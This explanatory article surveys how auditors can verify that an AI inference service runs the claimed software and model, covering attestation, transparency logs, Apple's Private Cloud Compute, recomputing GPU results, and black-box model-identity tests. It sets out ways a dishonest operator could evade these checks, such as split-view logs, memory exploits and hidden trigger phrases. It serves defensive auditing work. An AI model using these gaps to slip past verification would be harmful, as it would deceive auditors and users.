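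If the two values match, the machine started with the software the auditor expected. But the initial memory may contain little more than the operating system, and the model server loads later. Imamura describes two ways to check the model server as well. Linux can hash files as programs open them and add each hash to a log. After each entry, it replaces the value in a protected register with a single hash of the old value and the new entry. The signed report includes the register's value, so the operator can't remove or reorder entries without creating a mismatch between the log and the report. For containers, the report can instead include the hash of a policy that lists the permitted container images, and software inside the virtual machine blocks any others.

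Descriptions of the open-source system Confidential Containers differ on how much it verifies. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), from the companies OPPO and Phala, criticises it for attesting only the operating system and leaving the containers unverified. Imamura describes it as including a container policy in the signed report. The difference may be due to configuration, so an auditor should ask exactly which files each measurement covers.

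An operator could also keep one attested server for auditors and send users' requests to a different server. Attested TLS prevents this by tying the encrypted connection to the signed report, so that only the attested machine can decrypt the request. This protects users only if their own software checks the report when connecting.

### A vLLM server tied to its weights

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, show how to attest a complete vLLM server. Their system, CORDE, is a form of confidential inference, in which the operator runs the model but can't read users' prompts. Its main purpose is to record every occasion on which user data leaves the protected environment. The prototype ran vLLM 0.31.0 and the model Qwen3-32B on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It ties the server's parts together as follows:

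- The processor's signed report covers the virtual machine's image and a container policy.
- The policy fixes the hash of each container image, the command that starts it and the directories it can use.
- The container image holds the expected hashes of the model's weights, its configuration and its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. A loader checks the downloaded files against these hashes before vLLM can open them.
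- Another program checks the GPU's own signed report, and vLLM starts only if that check succeeds.

Fixing the start-up command fixes its command-line options, which file hashes can't cover. The auditor should make sure the policy also fixes environment variables, including the one that selects vLLM's frontend program.

The processor's report covers the loader, and the loader, rather than the processor, hashes the weights. A loader could be written to hash the right file and then load another, so even someone who cares only about the weights needs to know that the server's binary matches its source. Shiina and colleagues leave this check to others, suggesting that the provider publish its source or commission an independent assessment. They also assume that vLLM does not send data outside the service.

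CORDE's logging added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took to complete a set of test tasks. Both versions ran in a confidential virtual machine, so the figure excludes any slowdown from confidential computing itself.

### Tying a safety test to the model

Hashing the weights is useful only if the auditor knows which weights somebody tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to link the hash to a test result. The model's provider sends encrypted weights to a trusted execution environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The environment runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, code and data. Neither party sees the other's files. Later, when a user sends a prompt, an attested server checks that its model's hash matches the one in the statement. It returns the response with a signed record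 of the model, prompt, response and test score.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on llama.cpp inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. The enclave had no GPU.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

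By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. They summarise the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of a CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running the model on a CPU, and they expect an overhead as small as five times with GPUs that support confidential computing.

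The GPU ran the model uncompressed, which probably explains much of its higher score. The design lets a provider prove that it made the compressed model from the full one, and then use the compressed model's result to approximate the full model's. With a gap of 7.5 percentage points, though, users of the full model should ask for a test of that model.

### Public logs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

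Users can't judge a measurement unless they know what it should be. A transparency log publishes the expected values in a list that the operator can add to but can't remove entries from without being noticed. The log usually combines the hashes of its entries, pair by pair, into one hash that covers the entire list. An operator could still show different lists to different people (a split view) or show everyone an old list. Shiina and colleagues note that the log's readers can detect this only by comparing what they see or relying on independent witnesses.

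The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers requests too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the device encrypts a request only for servers whose signed measurements match a release in a public log. Because every user's device makes this check, an operator can't run the logged release only on the servers that auditors inspect. The servers also can't compile or load new code while running, which avoids the problem of kernels generated at startup.

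Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a release can serve users for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools for checking the log, downloading the binaries and running them on a Mac. But Apple has released source code only for selected components.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, note that outsiders can't reproduce the builds and that the binaries have no symbols, but they found a mismatch with the published source by testing the live service. Each request includes a signed token showing that the device may use the service, and the published code checks the signature. When they replaced the signature with zeros, the server still answered. They concluded that the check exists but appears to be switched off. An attacker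 would still have needed a second, valid token, and the cause may be a setting rather than different code. Either way, attestation could not have revealed the problem, because it identifies the software image without testing how it behaves.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of the hardware. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two separate vendors, so an attacker must defeat more than one vendor's security. Apple promised to publish the binaries for these servers too, and said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

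### Which large providers offer it

Microsoft also sells attested inference. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes Microsoft's Azure service as running a language model in a confidential virtual machine on Intel processors. A published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be at an earlier stage. Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in June 2025, and in November 2026 Shiina and colleagues described both companies' efforts as "underway". An auditor of either company's main service therefore shouldn't assume that attestation is available. Confidential inference is mainly meant to keep prompts private, so even where a provider offers it, the auditor still has to find out whether anyone has matched the attested binaries to source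 code.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation requires trusting the hardware's manufacturer. Imamura also notes that researchers with physical access have extracted signing keys from current processors using cheap equipment, which would let them forge reports. An operator has physical access to its own machines, so a suspicious auditor should prefer servers in a neutral company's data centre. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and judged none adequate against an operator with the resources of a major state.

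Software can also change after the machine has started. An attacker can exploit a memory bug in the running server without changing the measurement taken at startup. Replacing a shared library also leaves the hash of the application that uses it unchanged. A Linux file log would record the new library when the server opened it, but not a change made directly in memory. The OPPO and Phala design reduces the risk with a one-way switch from a setup mode to a secure mode. Most servers don't ban new code as Apple's do, so kernels that vLLM compiles at startup need their own check.

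The most important limit for a source audit is that the auditor needs a reference hash with a known origin. If the operator supplies the hash, a match shows only that the server is running the file the operator chose. A reproducible build solves this because the auditor can build the audited source and calculate the hash from the result.

If the build isn't reproducible, the operator can compile the source inside a trusted execution environment. Hugenroth and colleagues introduced this method, called an attestable build, in 2025. The environment signs a statement that records the hash of the source and the hash of the binary compiled from it. The auditor checks that the source hash matches the audited source and that the binary hash matches the measurement from the live server. This works even if compiling again would give different bytes, so it could be a good solution for CUDA libraries.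 A corrupted compiler is still a risk, and the auditor can't inspect NVIDIA's compiler.

### Why the order of addition matters

An auditor can also test a server by running its requests again with the audited software. Ideally the results would be identical, but the same model often gives slightly different numbers on different systems. The reason is rounding, which also complicates proofs of equivalence. The format bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 then gives two answers:

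(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the upper sum, adding the first 1 to 256 gives 257, which the format cannot represent, so the result rounds back to 256. The same happens when the second 1 is added. In the lower sum, the two 1s are added first, and adding their total of 2 to 256 gives 258, which the format can represent. GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where the errors are smaller but arise in the same way.

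A language model adds up millions of products for every token, and a GPU divides these products into groups. The chip fixes the order of addition within the smallest groups. On an A100, for example, the circuit for matrix arithmetic adds eight products to a running total at a time. Software controls how the groups are combined, and the method depends on the library version and the size of the matrices. Changing the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together, changes the size of the matrices and can therefore change the answer.

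None of this is random, so Cankaya's repeated runs of vLLM, typically with prompts of about 10,000 tokens, matched bit for bit when the hardware, software versions, weights and batch size stayed the same. The number of other requests in a batch affected the results, but their content did not.

The exception was a few kernels that use atomic addition, which lets many threads add to the same total as each one finishes. The order of the additions depends on small timing differences, so it varies from run to run. Cankaya found such kernels only in some models compressed to integer formats. One version of Qwen 3 8B gave identical results with vLLM's marlin kernel but not with marlin turned off, because vLLM then used an older kernel with atomic addition. The auditor should therefore find out which kernels the server uses before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

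vLLM also has a setting that makes results independent of batch size, which Shiina and colleagues used. The operator then doesn't need to record the batch size, but the outputs no longer give away any extra requests that it ran without reporting them.

### Recomputing GPU results on a CPU

An auditor may not have the operator's type of GPU, and recomputing on another type hides many changes. Cankaya changed one setting at a time and compared results between A100 and H100 GPUs. Each value in the table is the difference that a change caused, divided by the ordinary difference between the two GPU types, so a value near 1 means that the change was invisible.

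| Setting changed | While reading the prompt | While writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the compressed weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Method of calculating attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Division of work among GPUs | 0.90 | Not given |

To avoid this problem, Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that reproduces the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, including the order of additions and every rounding step. NVIDIA's chips also use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials. For one of these, Cankaya ran all possible 32-bit inputs through a GPU and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table. A separate list records which routine cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library, uses for each matrix size.

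The emulator exactly reproduced the feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of each layer in the model Qwen3-4B, on A100, H100, L40 and L40S GPUs. It also matched the other part, attention, for 4,000 tokens, and a complete pass through all 36 layers on an A100. Cankaya built a version for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips but reported no results for it.

The one remaining mismatch occurred with a 100-token input on an H100, where 37.9% of the values in one step differed because cuBLAS used a routine that the emulator doesn't cover. This did not happen with inputs of 250 tokens or more. The emulator also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most of the leading models. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

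Emulation is slow, but the auditor needs to check only a sample. If the operator misreports a share p of its requests and the auditor checks k at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.1% and 3,200 checks, the chance is 96%. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could do this many checks a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, assuming requests of average length.

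### What a matching answer covers

Recomputation requires the operator to record the batch size at every step and the conditions Cankaya held fixed. Cankaya suggests that the operator also store a hash of one intermediate result from the model's last layer, because almost any change earlier in the calculation would alter that result.

This hash would not detect the change that Camargo describes, in which the server adjusts the logits before drawing a token, because the server calculates the logits after the last layer. The auditor must therefore also recompute the chosen tokens, which requires the temperature, the other sampling settings and the random numbers that the server used. The auditor should also compare the result with the answer the user received, since a dishonest operator could provide a clean record of a different run.

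Even a perfect match is evidence only about the requests checked. Suppose somebody has added code that changes the answer when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Every answer will match if no prompt in the sample contains the phrase. If one request in a million contains it, 3,200 random checks have about a 0.3% chance of including one. Code that copies prompts to another computer would pass however many requests the auditor checked, because it doesn't change the answers.

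Recomputation is most useful for the parts of the server that are hardest to match to source. It tests the closed NVIDIA libraries and the kernels that the server compiled at startup, at least for the inputs in the sample. Attestation covers all the code in the measured files, including code that no request has reached, so an auditor with access to both methods should use both.

### Testing which model is behind a service

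Customers usually have neither signed reports nor the operator's records, but they can still test whether the answers look like those of the model they are paying for. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) compares six such tests on services for coding agents, then introduces a new one.

The main difficulty is that an honest provider can change a model's behaviour without changing the model, for example by rewriting the system prompt or turning off step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B in nine reasonable configurations, and each of the six tests wrongly flagged at least one of them. Three of the tests, MET, RUT and IRIS, rejected the genuine model every time its reasoning was off.

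The researchers then adjusted five of the tests to allow for all the permitted configurations. The last two columns show how well each one separated the claimed model from the hardest-to-detect substitute. As before, an AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | What it examines | AUC for Qwen3.5-27B | AUC for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET | How the model continues passages from Wikipedia | 0.37 | 1.00 |
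| LLMmap | Replies to a few specially written questions | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| KBF | Wrong answers that the model gives repeatedly | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| IRIS | Replies to requests for random output | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| AgentProv | Choices between tools that do the same job | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| RUT | How replies rank among samples from the real model | Not given | Not given |

The low scores for Qwen came from substitutes made from the same weights, such as a version edited to stop it refusing requests. Changing the original model's system prompt can alter its behavior more than replacing it with one of these substitutes does.

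CertClaim combines several kinds of evidence and requires one permitted configuration to explain all of it. For example, a service's answers might fit the claimed model only with reasoning on, while its use of tools fits only with reasoning off. Each result looks acceptable separately, but CertClaim rejects the claim because no single configuration explains both. Across eight claimed models, it kept false accusations within its 5% limit in every setting and had an average AUC above 0.99, while the existing tests averaged below 0.77. These are the developers' own results, and they depend on a complete list of permitted configurations. An honest provider that used an unlisted configuration could still be falsely accused.

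Such tests reveal little about the server's software, because they are designed to ignore changes that leave the model the same. They also need trusted examples for comparison. For an open-weight model, the auditor can produce these by running the published weights. For a closed model, CertClaim takes them from the developer's own service. It can therefore catch a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, but it can't show that the developer is running the audited model.
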